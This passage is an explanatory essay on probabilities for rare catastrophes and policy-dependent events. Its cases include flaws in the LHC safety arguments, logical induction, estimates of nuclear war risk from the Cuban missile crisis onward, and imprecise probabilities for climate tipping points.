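Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this kind of worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument for safety is sound. A safety report can give only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. What we want is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

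Suppose the report gives a probability of one in a billion, and we think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. We still need the probability of catastrophe if it is flawed. Ord and colleagues also took this to be one in a thousand. The total is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Lowering the report's figure would hardly change this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) says that Michelangelo Mangano, one of CERN's reviewers, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. If we replace 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the formula and keep the other numbers, the answer is still one in a million.

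An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues gave examples of each. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. In 1954 the designers of a hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but had left the reactions of one kind of lithium out of their model. The calculations were wrong in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

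They roughly estimated P(not A) using a statistical model of retractions in medical journals, which implied that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also noted that Dar, De Rújula and Heinz needed about 30 steps to reach their bound. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, which is 150,000 times the bound.

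Ord and colleagues argue that when the report's figure is close to zero, allowing for error nearly always raises the total. A flaw could also mean the true risk is lower than the figure, but there is almost no room below it. For a report that gives 10%, the adjustment would be negligible. They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and that we should accept the report's one in a billion, the average is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million.

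### Catastrophe if the argument fails

The probability of one in a million depends entirely on the second one in a thousand, P(X | not A), which does not come from any calculation. If we keep the other numbers in the example and change only this one, the result varies enormously:

| P(X given not A) | P(X) |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
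| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

A mistake in an argument does not make its conclusion false. Retracted papers sometimes have true conclusions. Kent found loopholes in the strangelet bounds, but they gave him no positive reason to expect strangelets. So P(X | not A) is roughly the credence a person would have in the catastrophe if she set the argument aside and kept everything else she knew. For strangelets, that other knowledge includes the theoretical reasons for thinking they don't exist.

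Ord and colleagues thought the LHC's safety report was not enough by itself to justify running the machine. They supposed, for illustration, that the most we should accept is 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of catastrophe must then be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, P(X | not A), must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

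But choosing a value above 0.15% also needs an argument. They admitted that we have very little idea what the number should be, and the line for unlisted accidents at a reactor has the same difficulty. Their formula shows that a person cannot reasonably adopt one in a billion as her credence merely because it appears in a report, but it does not provide a replacement. The colliders' record since then doesn't settle the matter either, because we would expect years without a disaster whether the risk was zero or one in a million.

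Independent arguments help more. Ord and colleagues praised the analysis of LHC black holes by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who argued that the black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would keep their charge, and that even neutral ones, if dangerous, would already have destroyed dense stars that we still observe. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a billion.

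A common cause can make such a product far too small, as it did with the reactor's pumps, but here it may make the case stronger. Ellis and colleagues point out that a black hole would lose its charge through a process very similar to Hawking radiation. If physicists are wrong about Hawking radiation, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too. A black hole that failed to evaporate would then stay charged, and the Earth would already have stopped many like it, with no visible harm.

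### Doubt about a calculation

Using a probability for whether a calculation is correct raises a technical problem. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so under Kolmogorov's axioms it has a probability of 1, and a falsehood has a probability of 0. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

Someone who hasn't checked whether 7,919 × 6,841 = 54,173,879 might be 95% confident that it does. Because the equation is true, standard probability theory requires her to assign it a probability of 100%. The Dutch book argument leads to the same conclusion, since if she sells a ticket for 95 cents that pays $1 if the equation is true, she is certain to lose 5 cents. The formula of Ord and colleagues has the same problem. Once we have a physicist's calculations in front of us, whether they follow from his premises is a mathematical question, so the theory doesn't allow a 1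 in 10,000 chance that they don't.

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic version of the rules. He noted that the standard theory would require a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π to calculate it first, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. He replaced what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. If she has not calculated the millionth digit of π, she has ten possibilities and may give each a probability of 1/10. When she calculates it, she eliminates nine of them.

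Under Hacking's rules, a person's credences still have to add up, but only over possibilities she recognizes. She has to give a logical truth a probability of 1 only if she knows it is one. A Dutch book shows that she is irrational only if she could have recognized the loss from what she already knew. The seller of the multiplication ticket could not have recognized the loss without multiplying.

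With this change, people can be unsure about calculations and still use the ordinary formulas. But Hacking's rules do not explain why somebody should be 95% confident in a multiplication rather than 50%, or how her confidence should change as she works through it.

### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) described an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities each day. They interpreted each probability as that day's market price for a share that, like de Finetti's tickets, is worth $1 if the statement is true. Traders can buy or sell shares at that price.

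Garrabrant and colleagues define a logical inductor as a market in which no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount of money. This condition is weaker than that of the standard Dutch book argument, which requires prices that nobody could exploit, even with unlimited powers of calculation.

Suppose about a tenth of the digits of π are sevens, in an order that no fast program can predict. If the market kept pricing "this digit is a seven" at 5 cents, a trader could buy a share for each digit and make about 5 cents per share on average, so her profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price these shares at about 10 cents, long before anyone has calculated the digits.

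Garrabrant and colleagues proved from this one criterion that the probabilities become coherent in the limit. For example, if one statement implies another, its eventual probability is no higher than the other's. They also proved that a logical inductor learns to trust its future probabilities more than its present ones, a property related to considered credence. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so waiting for a proof would never settle bets on them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the algorithm values shares under every assignment of true and false still consistent with what has been proved. Such statements can therefore have probabilities between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation still add up to 1.

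All these guarantees concern the long run. A single badly priced share can cost the market only a limited amount, so the criterion allows a logical inductor to be completely wrong about any one calculation today. A physicist who wants to know whether a 30-step safety argument contains an error still has to check the steps and find out how often people have found mistakes in similar arguments.

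## The Cuban missile crisis: probability of an event that depends on decisions

Whether a nuclear war begins depends on people's decisions, unlike whether air can sustain nuclear fusion. People may decide differently once they hear how likely a war is.

The best-known estimates of this kind concern the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile bases in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October and prepared an invasion. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey (Katzenstein 2025, *The Missiles of 1962*). Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war "between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at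 1 in 100.

### Where the two numbers come from

Kennedy's figure comes from a 1965 book by his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen. According to Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Kennedy told Sorensen soon after the crisis that this was the chance he had given, at the time, of the Soviets going to war. The political scientist Graham Allison has dated the remark in two ways. In a 2012 broadcast on Connecticut Public, he said that Kennedy made the estimate "after the fact". In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, Allison (2022) writes that Kennedy confided it to his brother in the middle of the crisis. The 2012 version fits Sorensen's account better.

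Bundy gave his figure in a 1988 book, 26 years after the crisis. The historian Thomas Blanton, in a 1997 book review on the National Security Archive's website, quotes him as adding that "the risk can be very small indeed and still much too large for comfort". Others in Kennedy's circle disagreed just as widely. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) quotes Douglas Dillon, who saw no "real risk of a nuclear exchange", and Robert McNamara, who feared he might not live to see another Saturday.

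Kennedy and Bundy may have had different events in mind. Scouras describes Kennedy's figure as the chance of the Soviets going to war, while Blanton's review treats both figures as odds of *nuclear* war. If Kennedy meant any war and Bundy only a nuclear one, both could be right only if 2 or 3% of such wars would have become nuclear. So low a share is hard to believe now, because veterans of the crisis revealed at conferences between 1987 and 1992 that the Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear warheads, which they might have used against an invasion.

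### What could have made either number correct

The probability of peace was 99% if Bundy's figure was right and 50 to 67% if Kennedy's was. Someone who had found the two figures equally credible beforehand should therefore be 60 to 66% confident in Bundy's afterwards, so the outcome refuted neither estimate. But either estimate could be correct only if there was some fact for it to match.

The probability of war could mean the share of similar crises that end in war. Hellman, a Stanford engineer who has long studied nuclear risk, found no other Cold War incident as dangerous as this one. On this reading, the class of actual cases has one member, the frequency of war in it is 0, and both men were wrong. Including imagined crises requires a rule for what counts as similar, and facts learned later make that rule harder to choose. American destroyers attacked three Soviet submarines during the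 crisis. Americans learned only about forty years later that each carried a nuclear torpedo, and crew members of one said that their captain had ordered its torpedo armed. War is presumably more common in imagined crises where submarines carry such torpedoes, and Kennedy did not know whether these submarines did.

A second candidate is the objective chance of war on a given day. This depends on the full state of the world, including facts unknown in Washington, so the torpedoes affect it directly, as do the roughly 100 tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. In a 2012 article, Allison wrote that the local Soviet commander could have launched these weapons without further codes or orders from Moscow, although Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* cautions that it is hard to be definite about what authority the troops had. Blanton writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just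 Isn’t What It Used to Be* that on 27 October American fighters carrying nuclear-tipped missiles flew over Alaska to protect a spy plane that had strayed over Siberia.

Other discoveries suggest that war was less likely. In 1987 the former secretary of state Dean Rusk revealed that Kennedy had been willing to propose a public exchange of the Cuban and Turkish missiles if the crisis went on much longer. Khrushchev was horrified when Fidel Castro hinted at nuclear war. Allison claims that nothing historians have found since has lengthened the odds of war, which seems too strong if "odds" means the chance. The chance must also have changed from day to day, but Kennedy gave one figure for the whole crisis. If the world is deterministic, the chance may have been 0 throughout.

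The last candidate is the probability supported by the evidence available at the time. That evidence did not include the torpedoes, so learning about them cannot show directly that Bundy's number was too low. Scouras notes that both men could have imagined such dangers and allowed for them, so it is unclear whether the facts would have changed their estimates. Reactor engineers face the same problem with accidents that are not on their list. A president whose navy was hunting submarines ought to have left some room for surprises, and the number of surprises that later came to light suggests that Dillon left too little.

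But the evidence also differed from person to person. Kennedy negotiated secretly without telling all his advisers. Bundy, writing in 1988, knew that no war had occurred, so given everything he knew by then, its probability was 0. He must therefore have left the outcome out of his estimate of 1 in 100, and it is unclear what else he left out. Hellman's estimate, that a crisis like that of 1962 has more than a 10% risk of escalating to full-scale nuclear war, relies heavily on the submarines, so it is a probability given today's evidence.

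This third reading makes the most sense of the disagreement, because people can argue about what Kennedy knew and how strongly it pointed to war. Even on this reading, the probability is imprecise. The evidence available in October 1962 probably rules out Dillon's view, but it is hard to see how it could have supported one in three over one in five.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war

Another way to estimate the probability of nuclear war is to count the years without one. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If we treat each of the 80 years since then as a trial with the same unknown chance of nuclear war, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/82, or 1.2%, for the next year.

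Instead of Laplace's equal starting weights, the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a curve over the possible frequencies φ proportional to 1/√(φ(1 − φ)), which has more weight near 0 and 1. It gives the same answers whatever scale one uses to describe the frequency, so it avoids the trouble with the cubes. Both curves belong to a family in which, after *k* occurrences in *n* trials, the probability of another is

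(*k* + *a*)/(*n* + 2*a*),

with *a* = 1 for Laplace and *a* = 1/2 for Jeffreys. After 80 peaceful years, Jeffreys' curve gives 0.5/81, or 0.6%. More peace would not close the gap. As long as *k* is 0, Laplace's answer stays about twice Jeffreys', even after a thousand years.

The answer also depends on whether 1945 is included. If it is, there is one year of nuclear war in 81, and the two rules give 2.4% and 1.8%. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) doubts that 1945 is relevant today, partly because Japan did not know nuclear weapons existed, so the threat of their use could not have made it surrender.

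One can also count crises or false alarms as trials, instead of years. Hellman lists 25 other dangerous episodes between 1961 and 2022, some of them false alarms or war games, for a total of 26 with the missile crisis. The table's figure of 1,000 false alarms is only an illustration. The last column multiplies Laplace's figure by the average number of such trials per year since 1945.

| Trial | Number without nuclear war | Laplace, per trial | Jeffreys, per trial | Laplace, per year |
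|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 80 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| A dangerous episode | 26 | 3.6% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| A crisis as severe as 1962 | 1 | 33% | 25% | 0.4% |
| A false alarm | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.2% |

When there are many trials, the yearly probability of war hardly depends on which kind of trial we count, because the more often something has happened without a war, the lower the estimated chance of war each time. The choice matters when the coming year is unusual. On the day after a spy plane photographs missile sites, counting severe crises gives a 33% chance of war, while counting years still gives 1.2%. The 33% matches Kennedy's lower figure only by coincidence, since Laplace's rule gives 50% before any trials and 33% after one peaceful ending.

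Hellman uses the historical record and his own judgement to estimate that before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the risk of a major nuclear war was about 1% a year, give or take a factor of three. At 10% a year, the chance of getting through the previous sixty years without such a war would have been e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400. At 0.1% a year, we could expect to last for 1,000 years, but those years would contain ten to twenty crises like the one in 1962, and he doubts that we would survive so many.

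The first half of this argument relies only on the historical record, but the second half depends on the probability that a severe crisis ends in war, which Kennedy and Bundy disagreed about. If one such crisis occurs every 60 years, Kennedy's estimate of 1 in 3 implies an annual probability of war of about 0.56%, and Bundy's 1 in 100 implies about 0.017%. Hellman's minimum of 10% implies 0.17%, which is below his range for the annual probability, so he needs either a higher figure for severe crises or a substantial risk from smaller ones.

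A count also ignores how close each trial came to nuclear war, so Laplace's rule treats 1962 like any other year without one. In a chapter on applying reactor-style risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, Hellman notes that a cooling pump can usually be classed as working or failed, whereas crises lie on a continuum and are hard to rank. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, split the problem into 14 scenarios by factors such as whether a state intends to strike first and whether a conventional war precedes the nuclear one. This makes records of near misses easier to use, but someone still has to judge how often each kind of near miss would have become a war.

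### What experts and forecasters say

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. In it, 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the probability that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. Participants typically spent nine hours on two questionnaires and explained their reasoning in writing. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. A sample of the American public gave 10%.

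Spread evenly over the period, these medians come to about 0.25% a year for the experts and 0.05% for the superforecasters. Both are well below the base rates in the table, but the event is much narrower, since a nuclear war could kill far fewer than 10 million people.

In an earlier survey, from 2005, the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 security experts for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The median answer was 20%, but answers ranged from 0 to 100%. No attack occurred in those ten years, which proved only the answers of 100% wrong.

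The war in Ukraine produced similar disagreement. Forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the risk of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%. Hellman compared each year of the war to one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a chance of about 17%. Even at that rate, a four-year war would have a 48% chance of not leading to nuclear war. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their highest estimate was four million times their lowest.

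To find the source of such differences, the Carnegie Endowment held three workshops in 2024 with 36 forecasters, nuclear experts and other specialists. The participants considered a set of invented crises, each beginning with 25 deaths in 2029, and estimated the probability of escalation from each stage to the next, up to a nuclear strike on an American state. For one crisis with China, their implied probabilities of such a strike differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, the average wait for an all-out nuclear war would be 11 seconds by one participant's estimates and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

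Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages accounts for part of the spread in the estimates. Someone who puts 10% on each of five stages ends up at 1 in 100,000, and someone who puts 1% on each ends up at 1 in 10 billion. But the participants also disagreed about how a war would start. Each tended to think that one path would account for 70 to 75% of all-out wars, and together they named at least five different paths in every scenario. Their field of expertise made no difference to their estimates. A median of 5% doesn't show how far apart such opinions are.

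### Forecasts that change the outcome

The journalist Bob Woodward reports that in the autumn of 2022, American intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled the Russian troops in Kherson. According to the Carnegie Endowment, fear of this apparently set off a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. If the warnings worked, the forecast helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons.

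Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability *p* of war, and *g*(*p*) is the chance of war once leaders have reacted to the forecast. The forecast is right only if *p* = *g*(*p*). If higher forecasts make leaders more careful, *g*(*p*) might be 0.5 × (1 − *p*). Publishing 0% then leaves the chance at 50%, while publishing 50% lowers it to 25%. The only forecast that equals the resulting chance of war is one in three.

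There is always at least one such number if the reaction changes continuously with the forecast. But if leaders ignore any forecast below 20%, which leaves the chance of war at 40%, and act on any forecast of 20% or more, which cuts the chance to 5%, then no published number is correct, because publishing 40% lowers the chance to 5% and publishing 5% leaves it at 40%. The forecaster can still say what the chance would be if nobody reacted, but if people do react, the outcome will not show whether she was right.

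### Probabilities of one's own choices

Kennedy had a further difficulty because the risk of war depended partly on his own actions. Could he have a credence that he would invade Cuba while he was still deciding whether to do it?

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a theory of how a person should choose between her options should not include her own probabilities for choosing each one. Betting shows why such probabilities are odd. Suppose someone offers Kennedy a ticket that pays $1 if he orders an invasion. He can make the ticket pay whenever he likes, so the price he accepts reveals his plans, and a large enough prize would give him a reason to invade. Isaac Levi argued that deliberation crowds out prediction, because people can deliberate only about acts they regard as open to them. If Kennedy was sure that he would choose the best option, and already had probabilities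 for what he would choose, he would have to give every inferior option a probability of 0. He would then no longer regard those options as open, so he would have nothing to decide.

James Joyce replied in 2002 that the trouble with bets shows only that they are a bad way to measure credences about one's own choices. On his view, Kennedy could be 30% confident that he would invade, and his confidence would change as he deliberated and settle when he decided. Unlike other credences, it would not have to fit the past evidence about how he behaves. If Kennedy became convinced that he would not invade, and the choice was his, his conviction would be good evidence that he wouldn't.

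Joyce's reply seems right about what a person can believe, since people do make guesses about decisions they have not finished making. But much of Levi and Spohn's point still holds here. If Kennedy's credence that he would invade depends on his deliberation, he cannot use it as independent evidence about what to do. This problem arises only for the person who is deciding, so Kennedy and Khrushchev could each have an ordinary credence about what the other would do. On Scouras's account, Kennedy's estimate was about the Soviets' choice, but that choice depended on whether American bombers attacked Cuba.

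### Which policies a number takes as given

Kennedy's advisers needed a separate probability for each course of action, but they did not have to estimate which one he would choose. The historians James Blight and David Welch, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, say the hawks favoured the action most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves favoured the one that made nuclear war least likely.

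An outsider's overall probability of war is a weighted average over Kennedy's possible choices. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that he orders an air strike, which would carry a 70% risk of war, and a 60% chance that he negotiates a deal, which would carry a 10% risk. Her probability of war is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 34%, close to the lower end of Kennedy's range. If she then learns that Kennedy has ruled out the air strike, it drops to 10%, although her estimates of the risk under each policy have not changed. To choose between the policies, Kennedy needed the 70% and the 10% rather than the 34%.

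Conditional probabilities can mislead too, because a policy may be a sign of good relations as well as a cause of safety. War is less likely if Russia and the United States sign an arms control treaty, partly because there would be fewer weapons and partly because two governments that can agree on a treaty were probably getting on better already. Only the reduction in weapons is a reason to sign. Williams and colleagues therefore told their participants to count only the change in risk that a policy would cause. The median expert thought that a secure crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 25%, and that a package of six policies would halve it.

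The same experts gave the network only a 15% chance of being set up. For someone who held all these median views, the risk before 2045 would be about 3.9% with the network and 5.2% without it. The overall 5% would then mostly reflect the risk in a future where governments never set it up.

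## Climate tipping points: ranges instead of single numbers

Kennedy put the odds of war, perhaps loosely, at between one in three and even. Some philosophers and statisticians think a range is often the right answer, because the evidence is too thin to support a single number. Climate scientists have given such ranges for tipping points, which are thresholds at which a little more warming causes a disproportionately large change.

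### The 2009 survey

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked experts about five such changes:

- The Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south, largely shuts down.
- The Greenland ice sheet melts almost entirely.
- The West Antarctic ice sheet breaks up and leaves an archipelago.
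- At least half of the Amazon rainforest turns into seasonal forest, savannah or grassland.
- The tropical Pacific shifts towards the warm conditions of El Niño, which now come and go every few years.

Fifty-two scientists filled in a computer questionnaire between October 2005 and April 2006. They chose the events they knew about and gave separate answers for three levels of warming by 2200, measured from the year 2000: less than 2 °C, 2 to 4 °C, and more than 4 °C. Like the separate probabilities for each of Kennedy's options, these answers don't include a prediction of what people will choose to do. Nine declined to give any probabilities.

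An ice sheet may take many centuries to melt, so the question was whether warming would *trigger* each change, meaning start it or make it inevitable. This makes the forecasts hard to check, because people in 2200 might still not know whether the loss of Greenland's ice had become inevitable.

The scientists first said whether triggering or not triggering was more probable. They then identified the verbal probability labels that did not fit their beliefs. Finally, they gave a cautious lower and upper bound for the probability.

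About a third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 100%, and several expressed almost complete ignorance. The ranges were still informative, because their lower bounds rose with warming. The lower bound was zero in 71% of the answers for low warming and in 10% of those for high warming. For warming above 4 °C, most experts put the lower bound above 10% for every event, and above 50% for Greenland and the Amazon.

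Kriegler and colleagues then averaged the bounds from the most knowledgeable experts on each event, and used the averages to calculate the probability of triggering at least one of the five. They had no good way of deciding how much weight each expert deserved. So they did the calculation once with equal weights, and once allowing each expert to count for anything from nothing to twice an equal share, whichever made the range widest. This gave two lower bounds for each level of warming:

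| Warming after 2000 | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, variable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 °C | 10% | 0% |
| 2 to 4 °C | 36% | 16% |
| More than 4 °C | 69% | 56% |

The upper bound was about 100% in every case except low warming with equal weights, where it was 86%. The headline figures were the more cautious ones, 16% for medium warming and 56% for high.

Part of the difficulty is that the events are linked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains how even two exact probabilities can produce a range. Suppose a lasting El Niño has a probability of 30% and the loss of the Amazon rainforest 20%. If the forest dies only in futures with a lasting El Niño, the probability of at least one of the two is 30%. If they never happen together, it is 50%, and if they are independent, it is 44%. Someone who knows nothing about the link can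 say only that the probability is between 30 and 50%. Kriegler and colleagues therefore asked how much each change would raise or lower the probability of the others, and included the answers in their calculation.

*The odds of tipping* (2009), the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release about the survey, reported a one in six chance of at least one such change with 2 to 4 °C of warming. The survey's result was a range from 16% to about 100%, so the press release presented the lower bound as an estimate. Even the 16% is a cautious summary of what experts believed in 2006, and the objective chance could be lower.

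### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, also reports ranges, although readers may not notice them. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of 66 to 100%, "very likely" 90 to 100%, "about as likely as not" 33 to 66%, "unlikely" 0 to 33%, and "very unlikely" 0 to 10%. The scale has no term for "between 10 and 80%", the kind of answer many of the surveyed experts gave.

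Authors can also mislead readers by using the scale's words loosely. Kriegler and colleagues quote the IPCC's 2007 conclusion that abrupt climate changes "are not considered likely" in this century. On the scale, "not likely" excludes only probabilities above 66%, whereas "unlikely" would have excluded everything above 33%.

The IPCC's second scale is for confidence in a finding, and runs from very low to very high. It reflects the amount and quality of the evidence and how well studies agree. Confidence is not a probability. For example, authors who have high confidence that a coin is fair can also have high confidence that heads is about as likely as not.

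The IPCC has used both scales for the Atlantic overturning circulation. In 2013 it judged a collapse this century "very unlikely", which means a probability of at most 10%. In 2021, in its most recent full assessment of the physical science, it expressed medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, but gave no probability. According to *Public perceptions of climate tipping points*, the same round of IPCC reports concluded that tipping points cannot be ruled out, which is compatible with any probability above zero.

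Later research has not produced an agreed figure. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues reported that a weakened circulation survived in all 34 climate models, even under extreme conditions. In the same year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues found that, in simulations that continue past 2100, the circulation became extremely weak in every model run with high emissions and in some run with lower emissions. Part of the disagreement is about how weak a circulation must become to count as collapsed.

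### Does ignorance mean 50%?

Some researchers avoid ranges by building the uncertainty into a simulation. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* describes a model of the two ice sheets, the Amazon and the Atlantic circulation. For each path of future temperature, the researchers ran the model with 11,000 combinations of values for unknown quantities such as the tipping thresholds. They define the tipping risk as the percentage of runs in which at least one of the four tips.

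As with the San Francisco earthquake forecast, the probability of crossing a threshold depends on how often the computer draws each value. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* reports that replacing one distribution with another changed this probability. For Greenland, one option was to give equal weight to every threshold from 1 to 4 °C. That implies a one in three chance that 2 °C of warming would cross the threshold, but the true distribution is unknown.

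Equal weights may seem natural to someone who knows nothing. Laplace proposed using them whenever we are equally uncertain of each possibility, a rule now called the principle of indifference.

As with the cubes in the first section, the same ignorance about the five tipping events gives different probabilities depending on how we divide up the possibilities before weighting them equally. If we divide the future into "at least one event" and "no event", the probability of at least one is 50%. If we count how many events occur, from none to five, there are six possibilities and the probability is 5/6, or 83%. If we list every combination of events, there are 32, and only one of them contains no event, so the probability is 31/32, or 97%.

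We cannot always avoid this by choosing the most natural description, because two descriptions may be equally natural. Climate models include the speed at which ice falls through clouds and the time it stays in them, which are inversely related. Suppose we know only that the speed is between half and twice some standard value, so the time is too. The probability that ice falls more slowly than the standard is 1/3 if we give every speed equal weight, but 2/3 if we give every time equal weight.

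Jon Williamson, who defends a more general version of the principle, argues that our choice of language already contains some of our evidence. This may help when there is a reason to describe a problem one way rather than another. But scientists have reasons to use both the speed and the time, and nothing about falling ice makes either more basic.

### Sets of probability functions

An imprecise probability uses a set of probability functions instead of choosing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have an exact opinion about everything. The lower probability of an event is the lowest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. If the range for an event is 10% to 80%, the range for it not happening is 20% to 90%, because each member's two probabilities add up to 100%.

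A range like this differs from an engineer's curve over the frequency of meltdowns because nobody assigns weights to the probabilities in it. Kriegler and colleagues point out that if someone did, only the weighted average would matter for a bet, and she would act as if she had a single probability. Someone with a range of 10 to 80% will pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and will sell one for 80 cents or more. At prices in between, she may refuse to buy or sell.

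The range also leaves out some of the information in the set. For a coin of completely unknown bias, heads and tails each have a range of 0 to 100%. But in every member of the set, the two probabilities add up to 100%, and one head is at least as probable as two heads in a row.

When evidence arrives, we update each probability in the range by Bayes' rule. Suppose the range for an event is 10 to 80%, and we observe something that was ten times as probable if the event is coming as if it is not. The lowest probability rises from 10% to (10 × 0.1)/(10 × 0.1 + 0.9), or 53%, and the highest rises from 80% to 98%. The new range, 53 to 98%, is higher and narrower.

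But a range of 0 to 100% stays at 0 to 100% after the same observation. A member at 0 stays there, and every value between 0 and 100% is still held by some member after the update. Peter Walley, a statistician who developed much of the theory, accepted that a person who starts from complete ignorance in this sense cannot learn. He thought this a small loss, because slightly narrower ranges do allow learning. But someone who wants to learn from evidence then has to exclude some probabilities before seeing that evidence.

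A set of expert opinions can also preserve an agreement that is lost when the opinions are averaged. Suppose two experts agree that the tipping of the Amazon and the tipping of Greenland's ice are independent events. One gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. Their probabilities for both events happening are then 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18. But their average for each single event is 1/2, so independence would require 1/4. The events are therefore not independent under the averaged probabilities, although both experts think they are. A set containing only the two experts' opinions avoids this problem because the events are independent in each opinion.

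### Joyce's case for ranges

The philosopher James Joyce argues that when evidence is vague, rationality requires anyone, however clever, to use ranges. He distinguishes the balance of evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much of it there is). If we have seen a coin tossed a hundred times and about half the tosses were heads, we have weighty evidence that it is fair. If we have never seen a coin tossed, we have almost no evidence about it, but what we have is equally balanced between heads and tails.

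A single probability would be 50% for both coins. Joyce would use exactly 50% for the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 100% for the second. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) quotes Joyce calling imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

The first 50% is more resilient, since one more toss would hardly change it. A defender of single numbers can point to this difference, but it does not explain why many people would rather bet on the first coin than the second when there is only one toss.

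The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a version of this preference. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Let *r*, *b* and *y* be a person's probabilities for the three colours. If she prefers whichever bet she thinks is more likely to win, the first choice requires *r* > *b*. The second requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and therefore *b* > *r*, so no single set of probabilities fits both choices.

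The choices make sense if probabilities can be ranges. The probability of red is exactly 1/3, while the probability of blue can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The probability of "blue or yellow" is exactly 2/3, while that of "red or yellow" can be anywhere from 1/3 to 1. A person who compares the lowest probabilities will choose red in the first case and "blue or yellow" in the second.

It is less clear that people are right to choose this way. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that they do so out of habit, because in real life someone who offers a bet may have fixed the odds. Some experiments have also found people choosing this way less often than philosophers and economists tend to assume. Joyce's main argument doesn't depend on these choices, though. Even someone who never bets could accept it, because she would be claiming more than her evidence supports if she gave an exact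 number.

### Three ways to act on a range

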